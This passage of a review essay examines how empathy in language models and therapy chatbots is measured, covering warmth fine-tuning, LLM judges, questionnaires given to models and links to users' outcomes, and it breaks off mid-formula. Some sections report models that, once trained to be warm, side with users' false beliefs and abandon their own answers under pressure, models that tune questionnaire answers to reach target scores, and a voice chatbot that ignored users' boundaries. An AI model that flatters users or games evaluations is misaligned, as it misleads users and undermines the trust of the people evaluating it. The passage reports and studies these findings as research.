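The paper is about warmth more than empathy. Its 2025 preprint was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, but the final title drops "empathetic". The final version defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, signalling trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. A shop assistant can give that impression without understanding a customer's feelings. The rewriting instructions asked for empathy specific to the user's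 situation, but also for informal language, reassurance and the word "we", so the experiment can't show which of these led to the errors.

### The control without a change of tone

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, from October 2026, disputes the conclusion, arguing that models lose accuracy mainly because the training conversations differ from the test questions, whatever the tone. The researchers tested this by training three small open models on different versions of 15,870 conversations, including one with the chatbot's original replies and one with warm rewrites. The table averages the published results for the three models.

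| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy of counselling answers, scored 1–5 by GPT-4o | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Accuracy fell by about the same amount in both versions, while the empathy scores ended up 1.1 points apart. This is useful discriminant evidence, because the judge's empathy score rose without a matching change in accuracy. However, the evidence is about models rather than individual replies. GPT-4o scored the empathy of counselling answers, and other tests measured accuracy on other questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a factual mistake in a reply would affect that reply's empathy score.

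The experiment is less decisive as an answer to Ibrahim and colleagues. It used about ten times as many conversations as they did and, for the open models, twice the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes a model. This heavier training alone may have done enough damage to hide any effect of warmth. The TruthfulQA and MedQA tests were also multiple choice. Ibrahim's warm models mostly kept their accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge too, so warmth may do more harm when a model writes a free reply. The warm replies had also been rewritten, which could have improved them in other ways, so a neutral rewrite of the same replies would be a better control.

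The experiment provides the least evidence about agreement. On its sycophancy test, the three models sided with the user about 95 per cent of the time before any training, so there was little room for warmth to increase that rate.

A second experiment in the same paper partly supports Ibrahim and colleagues. The researchers trained the same models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the test tasks, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task. They then tested whether the models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. Average honesty fell from 50 to 35 per cent when the training examples were all warm, but was 52 per cent when the tone varied. The varied examples included firm corrections of users' mistakes, which may explain some of the difference. Together, the two papers suggest that warmth need not make a model less accurate, but that training it to be warm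 in every situation can make it less honest.

Even if warmth caused errors, empathy and accuracy could still be different constructs. Alcohol slows people's reactions, but a breathalyser and a reaction test measure different things. Discriminant validity would fail if raters gave a reply a higher empathy score because it agreed with something false. Neither paper tested this, but one of Ibrahim and colleagues' examples, in which a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat, could be used to do so. Researchers could write two equally sympathetic replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, and ask a separate group to rate the empathy of each. If the reply that agrees scored higher, the empathy ratings would partly measure agreement with the user.

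Most conversations about feelings have no such clear answer. The mourner's sister may be unkind, or she may be grieving in her own way. "It hurts when she says you should be over it" acknowledges the mourner's feelings without judging who is right, while "Your sister's wrong" takes the mourner's side. On a good measure of empathy, a reply should score higher for acknowledging the feelings but not for taking sides.

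### Comparing replies of equal length

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* also introduced the Empathy Preference Benchmark, which tests whether automatic scores follow human judgments of empathy when other qualities stay the same. It contains about 1,000 cases, some about everyday troubles and some with a factual answer. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathic reply and an unempathic one with similar length and practical content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. People rated replies one at a time from 1 to 5, and nobody saw two replies to the same question. The researchers took the median of three to five ratings for each reply and checked whether each automatic scorer ranked the replies in the same order.

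| Automatic scorer | Empathic or unempathic, similar length | Empathic or short neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| Classifier trained on empathy ratings | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% |

The LLM judges' scores in the last column are near-perfect, but a program that always chose the longer reply would have done about as well. When the replies were of similar length, every scorer matched human judgments only 51 to 61 per cent of the time.

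That drop overstates the judges' weakness, because the benchmark counts near-ties in the human ratings as disagreements. No judge could be right about a pair that people rated the same, and some pairs are very close. In one, a user has packed every fork in the house and can't eat their takeaway. The "unempathic" reply opens by saying that these things happen to everyone, which some people would find kind. The low figures may therefore partly reflect how little difference people saw between the replies.

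SocioT Warmth, the automatic measure that Ibrahim and colleagues used to track their training, did far worse than chance against the short replies. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more likely a text is after a phrase such as "The friend said" than after "The stranger said":

warmth = log(probability after "friend" / probability after "stranger")

In a small set of test phrases, "Just OK." scored 0.187, while a reply of several sentences that expressed sorrow and offered to listen scored 0.091. The score may fall as short texts get longer. It may also reflect familiarity, since friends say "Just OK." to each other. In either case, it is a poor measure of empathy, and researchers shouldn't use it to compare replies of very different lengths.

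This doesn't overturn Ibrahim and colleagues' result. Their warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters against 877, so length might have raised the warmth scores somewhat. But human raters also found the warm models' replies warmer. The warmth measure also rose for all three models trained in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* on warm replies to that paper's own task-related questions. The measure seems able to detect warmth training in a given model, which is much easier than telling an empathic reply from a terse one.

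### A therapy session scored on a scale for therapists

The evidence so far concerns short replies, but Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026) scored whole sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people identify and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. Sixty-five students with mild or moderate distress each had one 30-minute typed session with a chatbot. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, which researchers also use for human therapists.

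The scale has a maximum of 66 points, and the usual threshold for competence is 40, which the chatbot reached in 30 of the 65 sessions. Dolan's (2026) news report for PsyPost, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, gives the chatbot's adjusted average as 38.1, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. The standardized difference was −0.30 across all the studies. Against the six highest-quality studies, it was only −0.08 and not statistically significant.

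Within the total score, the chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills, such as communicating empathy, validating feelings and working collaboratively. It did worse on skills specific to CBT: identifying a client's key beliefs, guiding the client towards insights and adapting the treatment to the individual.

One interpretation is that the scale separated empathy from technical competence. A kind friend may understand someone's fear of public speaking without knowing how to treat it. If raters had relied on one overall impression of the chatbot, their scores would probably have been more even.

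The other interpretation is that the empathy ratings missed part of empathy, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. To adapt a treatment to someone, a therapist has to understand what that person believes and fears, which is cognitive empathy. Suppose two students say they dread presentations. One fears looking stupid, and the other fears letting down their group. A chatbot that told both "That sounds really stressful" and suggested the same breathing exercise could score well for empathy even though its replies didn't reflect this difference.

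The study doesn't show which interpretation is correct, partly because its comparison with people is indirect. The raters knew they were scoring an AI, and they applied a scale designed for recordings to transcripts. A second model also monitored the time and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase of the session, so some of the poor adaptation may come from a fixed schedule rather than a failure to understand the client.

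*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* also evaluated a therapy chatbot using a detailed scale of the kind applied to psychotherapists, and found that the chatbot delivered some parts of the treatment better than others. Such scales can show where a chatbot failed, but not necessarily why. After each session, researchers could ask the client to name the belief or fear that mattered most, and ask the chatbot the same question about the client. If the chatbot gave the same answer as the client but chose an unsuitable exercise, it lacked technique. If it gave a different answer in a session that raters had scored highly for empathy, the empathy item did not detect a failure of understanding.

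## What empathy tests taken by the model itself show

A chatbot can be tested directly, for example by asking it what a client fears, without anyone rating its replies. Some researchers give the model a questionnaire written for people and treat its answers as a self-description. In *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities* (2023), for example, ChatGPT filled in the Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), rating how well each of 28 statements described it. Other researchers set tasks with scored answers, such as naming the emotion a situation would produce in someone.

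### Self-descriptions and ability in people

People's descriptions of their own empathy are a poor guide to how well they read others. Murphy and Lilienfeld's *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants. Self-rated cognitive empathy explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in performance on cognitive empathy tasks (a correlation of about 0.1). Self-rated affective empathy predicted performance about as well, although the tasks did not test whether people share others' feelings.

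Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition*, looked for a stronger link between self-reports and task performance by separating kinds of empathy and kinds of task. In three studies with 2,376 people, they found little sign of a stronger link. They suggest that people's general descriptions of themselves draw on beliefs about who they are, whereas task performance depends on what they do in one situation.

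Someone filling in the IRI can at least remember comforting a friend. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of earlier ones, so there is even less reason to assume its self-description is accurate.

### A task can also measure the wrong thing

Tasks don't depend on self-knowledge, but they need validation too. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people look at 36 photographs of eyes and choose which of four words describes what each person is thinking or feeling. It is one of the most widely used tests of this ability, but researchers disagree about whether it works.

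The photographs in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test came from magazines, so the "correct" answers rest on consensus. The test's creators kept an item if at least half of 225 people chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one wrong word. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in China where more than 60 per cent of participants chose a "wrong" answer to one item, which the researchers then rescored as correct. Higgins and colleagues also analysed nine samples of 558 to 9,267 people and found that neither a single factor nor separate factors for positive, negative and neutral expressions fitted any of them well.

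Some evidence also supports the test. *Does Having a Sibling Affect Autistic People's Empathy?* cites several studies that found good reliability. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* cites a correlation of 0.49 with a test about characters in a short story, but also notes a strong relationship with vocabulary. In *Development and validation of the Korean version of the Reading the Mind*, Lee, Nam and Hur (2020) found that the three-factor structure fitted well among 200 Korean adults and that scores were stable over four weeks. They counted the lack of a significant link with the IRI's cognitive items as evidence of discriminant validity, but if both instruments are supposed to measure cognitive empathy, this result is a failure of convergent validity.

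Stable scores do not refute the criticism, because a test that measured only vocabulary could also rank people consistently. That possibility matters more for language models, which have large vocabularies whether or not they can read feelings.

### Strong cognitive scores and weak affective ones

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) gave 11 models tasks and a questionnaire between June and November 2024. The models ranged from TinyLlama, with about a billion parameters, to GPT-4o. The table shows average scores for three of the largest, which newer models have since replaced.

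| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange Stories: explaining lies, bluffs and misunderstandings (0–4) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.51 (British eight-year-olds) |
| Situational Test of Emotional Understanding: choosing the emotion a situation would produce | 80% | 71% | 73% | 71% (psychology students) |
| Seeing Emotions in the Eyes: naming emotions in photographs | 83% | 47% | 40% | 67% (master's students) |
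| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire: describing one's own empathy | 14 | 12 | 12.5 | about 44.5 (psychology students) |

Williams and Rosman conclude that large models have much less affective empathy than people but consistently outperform people in cognitive empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. All the comparison groups for the Strange Stories were children. Only GPT-4o clearly beat the psychology students at understanding emotions, and its lead on the photographs was not statistically significant. Gemini recognized anger in 81 per cent of the angry eyes but happiness in only 6 per cent of the happy ones.

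The emotional-understanding test is also about how people generally feel, so a high score doesn't show that a model can read a particular mourner.

The problem with the second half of the conclusion is that Williams and Rosman measured cognitive empathy only with tasks and affective empathy only with a questionnaire. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the trait and the method changed together, so the gap could come from the difference between tasks and self-descriptions, not between two kinds of empathy. In people, too, scores from the two methods barely correlate.

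The questionnaire scores look odd because five models scored exactly 0. The standard Toronto questionnaire has 16 items worth 0 to 4 points each, and half are worded so that agreement shows a lack of empathy. Under the standard scoring, a model that answered "never" to everything would get 32 points for rejecting those eight unempathic statements. To score 0, it would have to answer "always" to all eight and "never" to the rest. It seems more likely that some models declined to answer and received no points, or that the scoring did not reverse the points for the unempathic statements. Either would make the gap between models and people look larger than it is.

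### What an "affective empathy" answer could mean

Even a correctly scored answer would be hard to interpret. Williams and Rosman told the models to respond as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences, and attribute the low scores to a lack of genuine emotional experience. But a model trained to deny having feelings would score low, and one trained to play a devoted companion would score high. The answers show how a model describes itself under a particular instruction, and aren't evidence about whether it feels anything.

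Researchers also use "affective empathy" to mean different things. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) uses it to mean understanding emotions, which psychologists usually call cognitive empathy. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) uses it to mean producing a reply that suits the emotion the model has identified, which is closer to expressed empathy. A model could therefore have strong affective empathy in one paper and almost none in another without the results conflicting.

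Lin warns against this mistake, known as the jingle fallacy: treating different constructs as the same because they share a name. Lin recommends naming a measure after the behaviour it records. The Toronto score would then be called something like "agreement with statements about sharing feelings".

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human questionnaires may fail because they ask about the wrong things. Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In early 2026, 25 models from 17 developers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered every item 30 times.

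A factor analysis of the 240 items in agree-or-disagree form produced five factors, and Contreras kept the 100 items that fitted them best. Each resulting scale had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies by the same models to ordinary user requests. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

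| Factor | Self-description with human ratings | Self-description with LLM judges | Human ratings with LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges agreed moderately about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions hardly matched either. Four of the five correlations between self-descriptions and human ratings stay between −0.18 and 0.26 after correction for unreliability, so noise in the human ratings doesn't explain the mismatch. Verbosity is a partial exception, though the margin of error for its correlation includes zero. Models that described themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (r = 0.12).

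Responsiveness is the scale closest to empathy. Raters judged whether a reply "responded to the user's specific situation rather than giving a generic answer", a quality many of Hong's participants found missing in GPT-4o. But a reply can be specific without being empathic, as a restaurant recommendation can be. The scale's items are mostly about initiative and following instructions. Several statements about warmth, such as using encouraging language, ended up on the Deference scale instead, where agreeing with them lowers the score.

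Another weakness of the Responsiveness scale is that, according to the published item list, a model scores high by disagreeing with all 29 statements. A model that tended to disagree with everything would therefore look highly responsive, even though two of the statements are nearly opposites. One is about following instructions exactly as stated, and the other is about reinterpreting requests when their framing seems unhelpful. Contreras acknowledges that a general tendency to agree may inflate the scales' consistency. If such tendencies also helped create the factors, the questionnaire could fail to predict behaviour even if models could describe themselves accurately. The study is therefore better evidence that a consistent questionnaire can be invalid than that no questionnaire for models could work.

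On Responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions matched LLM judges' ratings better than people's ratings (0.53 against 0.18). A developer who checked the scale only against LLM judges would have thought it worked. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.04) before any correction for testing five factors, so another set of models might not show it.

### Plausible answers with the wrong structure

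In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested whether models can stand in for human survey respondents. They had 263 Lithuanian employees' answers to questionnaires about work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and job role, and asked each model to answer as each employee would.

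The models' answers were believable in many ways. Changing a profile from non-manager to manager moved the answers in the right direction and by about the right amount. But they varied too little, and subscales that were distinct in people's answers tended to overlap in the models'. On average, 67 per cent of the models' subscale pairs were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33 per cent in the human data.

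Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared factor loadings, using a measure on which 1 means an identical pattern. For work engagement, the models averaged 0.86, but randomly shuffling the items still gave an average of 0.76, and 10 of the 37 models did not clearly beat chance. The models did better on work performance, where all 30 with a usable factor solution beat chance.

One possible explanation is that a model reduces a profile to a single idea, such as "hardworking", and answers every item to match. Similarly, a model answering the IRI as a kind nurse might agree with every statement about perspective taking and concern. Each answer would be plausible, but across many such characters the two subscales could correlate far more strongly than the 0.31 that Wang, Li and colleagues found among Chinese students. The audit did not test this, since none of its questionnaires measured empathy,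 and the models were playing other people instead of describing themselves.

The best model scored 0.81 for overall similarity to the human data. A statistical program with no language ability, fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 employees scored 0.89.

### Remembered items and changed wording

Published tests appear in the text that models learn from. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that models could recall items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that has learned how the IRI is scored could therefore choose answers that produce a high score.

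Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found much less memorization. Models reproduced at most 4.7 per cent of the items word for word, perhaps because Lithuanian translations are rare online. But a model can pick the answer that sounds caring without having memorized the item. Contreras cites research in which models' answers became more socially desirable, by up to 1.2 standard deviations, as a questionnaire went on.

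Memorization can also raise task scores, because a model may have seen a story and its answer before. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 could track a character's false belief. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 per cent to zero when the object was placed on a box instead of in it. Wording can hide an ability too. GPT-4 failed a test about social blunders when researchers asked whether the speaker had known a fact, but passed when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker had known it or not. Both examples involve an old model, but researchers can check for the same problems in new ones by writing new stories, varying the wording and seeing whether the score holds.

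Questionnaire answers also change with the language and format of the items. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's audit, switching between Lithuanian and English moved the average answer to an item by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs. Contreras wrote 60 of 300 items as scenarios in which the model chose one of four responses. The scenarios and the ordinary statements were meant to measure the same tendencies, but their rankings of the models were unrelated (average r = −0.07).

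### What counts as one respondent

Asking GPT-4o to fill in the same questionnaire a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how GPT-4o answers, but it does not produce a thousand respondents. Lin calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such answers as though they came from independent participants. The right unit of analysis is the session for a claim about how much one model's answers vary, and the model for a comparison of models.

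Williams and Rosman treated each chat session as an independent observation and report a highly significant difference between GPT-4o and TinyLlama on the Toronto questionnaire (p < 0.001), with a test statistic of 100. Ten sessions with each model would give that figure if every GPT-4o score were higher than every TinyLlama score (10 × 10). But GPT-4o scored 14 and TinyLlama scored 0 in every session, so they in effect counted one result from each model repeatedly.

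Contreras avoided this by weighting the repeated runs so that each model counted once. The 25 models each completed the questionnaire 30 times. Treating the 750 runs as independent respondents would have given a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.46 around the verbosity correlation of 0.40. With 25 models, the interval was −0.18 to 0.70. Even 25 overstates the number of independent respondents, because some of the models came from the same developer and shared training data.

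## Whether higher scores predict what people do and how they fare

Models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched how they behaved. Ratings of their replies can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether they predict what the people who receive the replies do and how they fare. If feeling understood helps, mourners who receive highly rated replies should disclose more or feel less alone. Few studies have checked whether chatbot scores predict outcomes like these, but psychotherapy researchers have run such checks on human therapists' scores for decades.

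### Therapists' empathy and clients' progress

*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients. Therapists' empathy correlated 0.28 with how well clients did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33), so the two shared about 8 per cent of their variation. The correlation generally held across types of therapy and client problems, but its size varied considerably between studies.

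The correlation also depended on who judged the empathy. Ratings by clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, in which therapists guess how their clients would describe themselves. *Empathy* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the review with 59 samples, gives separate figures.

| Source of the empathy score | Average correlation with outcome | Sets of results |
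|---|---|---|
| Client's rating | 0.32 | 38 |
| Observer's rating | 0.25 | 27 |
| Therapist's own rating | 0.20 | 11 |
| Empathic accuracy test | 0.08 | 5 |

The figure for observers, 0.25, is the most relevant to chatbots because most chatbot scores also come from observers. But observers of therapy were typically trained raters who listened to several minutes of a session, and an online worker reading one reply has much less information to judge from.

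Clients' ratings may predict outcomes best partly because clients often rate both the therapist's empathy and the outcome. Someone who likes their therapist may call the therapist empathic and the therapy a success. The 2011 review found that empathy predicted satisfaction and similar global judgments slightly better than it predicted other outcomes, and it acknowledges that satisfaction partly overlaps with empathy.

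The 0.08 is weak evidence against cognitive empathy because it rests on only five sets of results, and the tests mostly asked therapists to predict answers to questionnaires rather than follow a client's feelings during a session. *Therapists' empathic accuracy toward their clients' emotions* (2019) examined feelings and found that when therapists misjudged their clients' positive emotions, clients reported more symptoms at the next session.

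These correlations don't show that empathy causes clients to improve. A client who is already recovering may view the therapist more favorably. Some clients are also easier to empathize with. Early studies found more empathy towards clients with milder problems, who might have done well with any therapist. Empathic therapists also tend to have other good qualities. In one older review, ratings of empathy correlated 0.62 with ratings of genuineness and 0.53 with ratings of positive regard.

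Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning clients to empathic and unempathic therapists, but Elliott and colleagues consider that impractical and unethical. Randomly assigning clinicians to empathy training is easier to defend. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* describes a meta-analysis by Howick and colleagues of seven randomized trials that compared patients of clinicians with and without this training. The patients had problems such as chronic pain, anxiety and irritable bowel syndrome. Those treated by trained clinicians did slightly better, by a standardized difference of 0.18 (0.03 to 0.32). A patient of a trained clinician would therefore have a 55 per cent chance of doing better than a patient of an untrained one.

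The effect is small, but it fits the idea that empathy helps. If the whole correlation of 0.28 were causal, training that raised empathy by half a standard deviation would improve outcomes by 0.14 standard deviations, close to what the trials found. But the training may also have changed other things, such as how clearly clinicians explained a treatment.

### Counting empathic remarks

Empathic-sounding remarks do not seem to be enough to help therapy clients. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, pooled 43 samples with 2,710 clients from studies that recorded how often therapists made "empathic reflections", remarks meant to show that they understood the client. The frequency of these remarks had virtually no relation to how well clients did during sessions or after treatment (r = 0.02).

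These studies counted every reflection equally, whether or not it was perceptive. In one transcript that Elliott and colleagues discuss, a therapist made an ambitious guess about why a client felt like a failure. The client sighed, stayed silent for almost nine seconds and said no. That guess would count the same as one the client had warmly confirmed.

The contrast between 0.28 and 0.02 may exaggerate the difference between quality and quantity. When a study reported only that a result was not significant, the 2023 review entered it as zero, which lowers the average. Many of its studies also concerned motivational interviewing for substance misuse, a narrower field than the earlier reviews covered. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about chatbot scores that rise with each validating phrase, because the phrase may not fit the conversation.

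### Whether people go on to say more

Researchers can check for disclosure sooner than recovery, by looking at the client's next remark. Chen and colleagues did this with transcripts of 1,573 sessions between human therapists and 37 clients. When an LLM scored a therapist's remark as more empathic, clients tended to disclose slightly more in their next remark (a coefficient of 0.086). They also tended to express more sadness, anxiety and similar feelings (0.118) and slightly less enjoyment (−0.037).

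The last two results make it harder to choose a criterion. People often have to talk about painful things in therapy, so an empathic remark that helps a client do so may make the client sound worse. A developer who judged a chatbot by how cheerful its users sounded in their next message could penalize good support.

All 119,233 client remarks came from those 37 people, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. LLMs also scored both the therapists and the clients from the same transcripts, so errors common to both scores could have created some of the link. A client halfway through a painful story invites empathy and may well continue whatever the therapist says. Researchers studying a chatbot could remove this last problem by randomly choosing between two replies at the same point in a conversation.

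### Choosing between a person and an AI

Another criterion is whether people seek out the source they rate more highly. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, ran four studies in which people chose who would reply to them. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning he had died in his sleep. They picked from a deck of cards labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", read a reply that really came from that source, and rated it. GPT-4o wrote the AI replies in the first two studies. The third used replies from earlier research, including human ones chosen for their quality or written by trained crisis responders.

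In the fourth study, participants described six of their own experiences and chose a source for the reply to each. For each source a participant chose, the researchers obtained a reply to one experience, up to two replies per participant. They then invited participants back to rate the replies.

| Participants | Situations | Chose a human | AI's lead on empathy, in points on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
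| 152 online participants | 20 imagined | 57.1% | 0.89 (average of six ratings) |
| 196 students | 20 imagined | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 195 students | 16 imagined, with selected human replies | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 148 online participants | 6 of their own | 58.4% | 0.26 |

Participants also felt more heard by AI than by people. AI was rated higher even though participants knew who had written each reply, and an AI label usually lowers ratings. The preference for people was consistent but modest, and about a quarter of participants in the first and fourth studies chose AI most of the time.

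Participants' choices arguably give reason to doubt their ratings. If AI replies made people feel better understood, people should want more of them. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron says that people's choices can reveal what they want. By that standard, a rating is weaker evidence because it takes little effort to give. Participants may have rated the AI highly for a well-written message that did little for them.

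The order of events weakens this argument, because people chose a source before they saw its reply. Each choice reflected what they expected of the source, not what they thought of the text. In the fourth study, people made all six choices before reading any replies. They still chose humans about as often as people in the first two studies, who read replies from both sources between choices and rated the AI's almost a point higher. Reading the higher-rated AI replies doesn't seem to have changed many people's choices, though the samples and situations differed. A more direct test would check whether people who had just rated an AI reply highly were more likely to choose the AI next time.

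Choices also seem to depend on things that an empathy rating leaves out. Rubin and colleagues found that people consistently chose human interaction when they wanted emotional engagement, and many would wait a substantial time for it, according to a summary of the research from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute. Cameron suggests that people might accept a less skilful reply from a best friend.

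But friendship cannot explain these choices, because the people replying were strangers. In the first two studies, research assistants had written the replies in advance to an imaginary person. Wenger and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have been averse to AI, as people are in other areas. They also found that AI had less of an advantage in ratings of how connected people felt to the responder and how authentic the reply seemed, which might explain the choices instead. Under either explanation, the empathy ratings could be accurate even though participants chose on some other basis.

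The findings on perceived effort give mixed support to Perry's view that empathy matters because it requires something of the giver. In the first study, participants who saw more effort in human replies relative to AI replies chose humans slightly more often. But participants on average thought the AI had put in more effort, perhaps because they answered as though it were a person. In the second study, effort ratings explained about half of the variation in each person's empathy ratings from one reply to the next, which may reflect a halo effect.

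The comparison is also weak because people rated only the replies they chose. Someone who never picked the AI never rated it, and people may have picked the AI for situations where a good reply was easier to write. In the fourth study, the comparison covers 119 people who received one reply from each source. Asking everyone to rate replies from both sources, whatever they chose, would remove this problem.

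Individual choices were also a noisy measure of a person's preference. In the second study, lasting differences between people accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in choices. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even the share of 20 rounds in which a person chose a human would then have a reliability of about 0.17. The study could therefore show what people choose on average, but not whether those who rate AI most highly are also the most likely to choose it.

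The choices are therefore weak evidence that the ratings fail to measure how empathic the replies seemed, but stronger evidence that the ratings are a poor way to predict whom people will turn to. Wenger points out in the Penn State interview that AI may be most valuable when nobody else is available, a situation none of the four studies included.

### Loneliness, dependence and symptoms

Choice studies take minutes, but a chatbot's benefits or harms may take weeks to appear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

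Participants rated the chatbot's empathy only once, at the end. Those who thought it recognized and cared about their negative feelings reported slightly more contact with other people (a coefficient of 0.05). Those who thought it shared their emotions were slightly more dependent on it (0.04). Both figures are adjusted for participants' earlier levels of contact or dependence. Fang and colleagues list only significant associations, and none is between perceived empathy and loneliness.

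If these links are real, they are a good reason to report subscales separately, because a total empathy score would combine a perception linked to more social contact with one linked to more dependence. But the links are small and come from an exploratory search through many perceptions. They also don't show that the perceptions predict the final outcomes, because participants reported both at the same time. Depending on the chatbot might have led someone to believe that it shared their feelings.

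The random assignment also helps in examining expressed empathy, because the three versions talked differently. Automated classifiers found empathetic responses in 47 per cent of messages from the text version, 43 per cent from the engaging voice and 29 per cent from the neutral voice.

| Version | Messages with an empathetic response | Loneliness compared with text | Dependence compared with text |
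|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 47% | – | – |
| Engaging voice | 43% | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Neutral voice | 29% | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The text version expressed the most empathy, but after adjustment for time spent, its users ended up slightly lonelier and more dependent than users of either voice. Users of the two voices ended up almost equally lonely, even though the voices' shares of empathetic messages differed by 14 percentage points. This pattern would be surprising if expressed empathy strongly reduced loneliness.

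The versions differed in much besides empathy, so the pattern doesn't show that empathy is useless or harmful. Typing is more private than speaking, and the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in 14 per cent of messages, compared with 3 per cent for the text version. People also spent longer with the voice versions, and longer daily use was associated with more loneliness and dependence. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether any version was better than none.

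In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waitlist control group. Symptoms fell more among those who used it. Participants also rated their therapeutic alliance with Therabot, which covers their bond with it and their agreement on goals and tasks. Alliance is related to empathy but is a different construct.

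To validate an empathy scale, researchers would need to find that users who gave higher empathy scores early in treatment improved more later, or that a chatbot version with higher scores produced better results than an otherwise identical one. Showing that a chatbot helps people is not enough, because something other than empathy could explain the benefit. Therabot's users, for example, might have improved because of its exercises, the regular attention or the expectation of getting better.

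### How noisy scores hide a real link

A study that finds no link between empathy scores and an outcome may simply be too small. Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, close to the figure for therapists. A single rater's empathy scores might have a reliability of 0.33, about what Rennie and colleagues found for one rater of counsellors, and a good loneliness questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.80. The attenuation formula then gives an observed correlation of:

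0.30 × √(0.33 × 0.80) = 0.15

The number of people needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation r, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is approximately:

people needed = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The study would need roughly 330 people with these measures, compared with 85 if the measures were perfect. Averaging scores from several raters would eliminate much of that difference.

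| Empathy score | Reliability | Correlation the study would see | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with a perfect outcome measure | 1.00 | 0.30 | 85 |
| One rater | 0.33 | 0.15 | 330 |
| Average of three raters | 0.60 | 0.21 | 180 |
| Average of ten raters | 0.83 | 0.24 | 130 |

Researchers who want recipients' own scores would have to average each person's ratings over several conversations instead.

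Chatbots add another difficulty, because most of their replies are warm and their scores may vary little. Psychotherapy researchers have had the same problem. In one study that the 2011 review describes, most therapists scored below the level thought to be effective, and no significant correlations appeared. If u is the spread of scores in a study divided by the spread in the wider population, the standard formula is:

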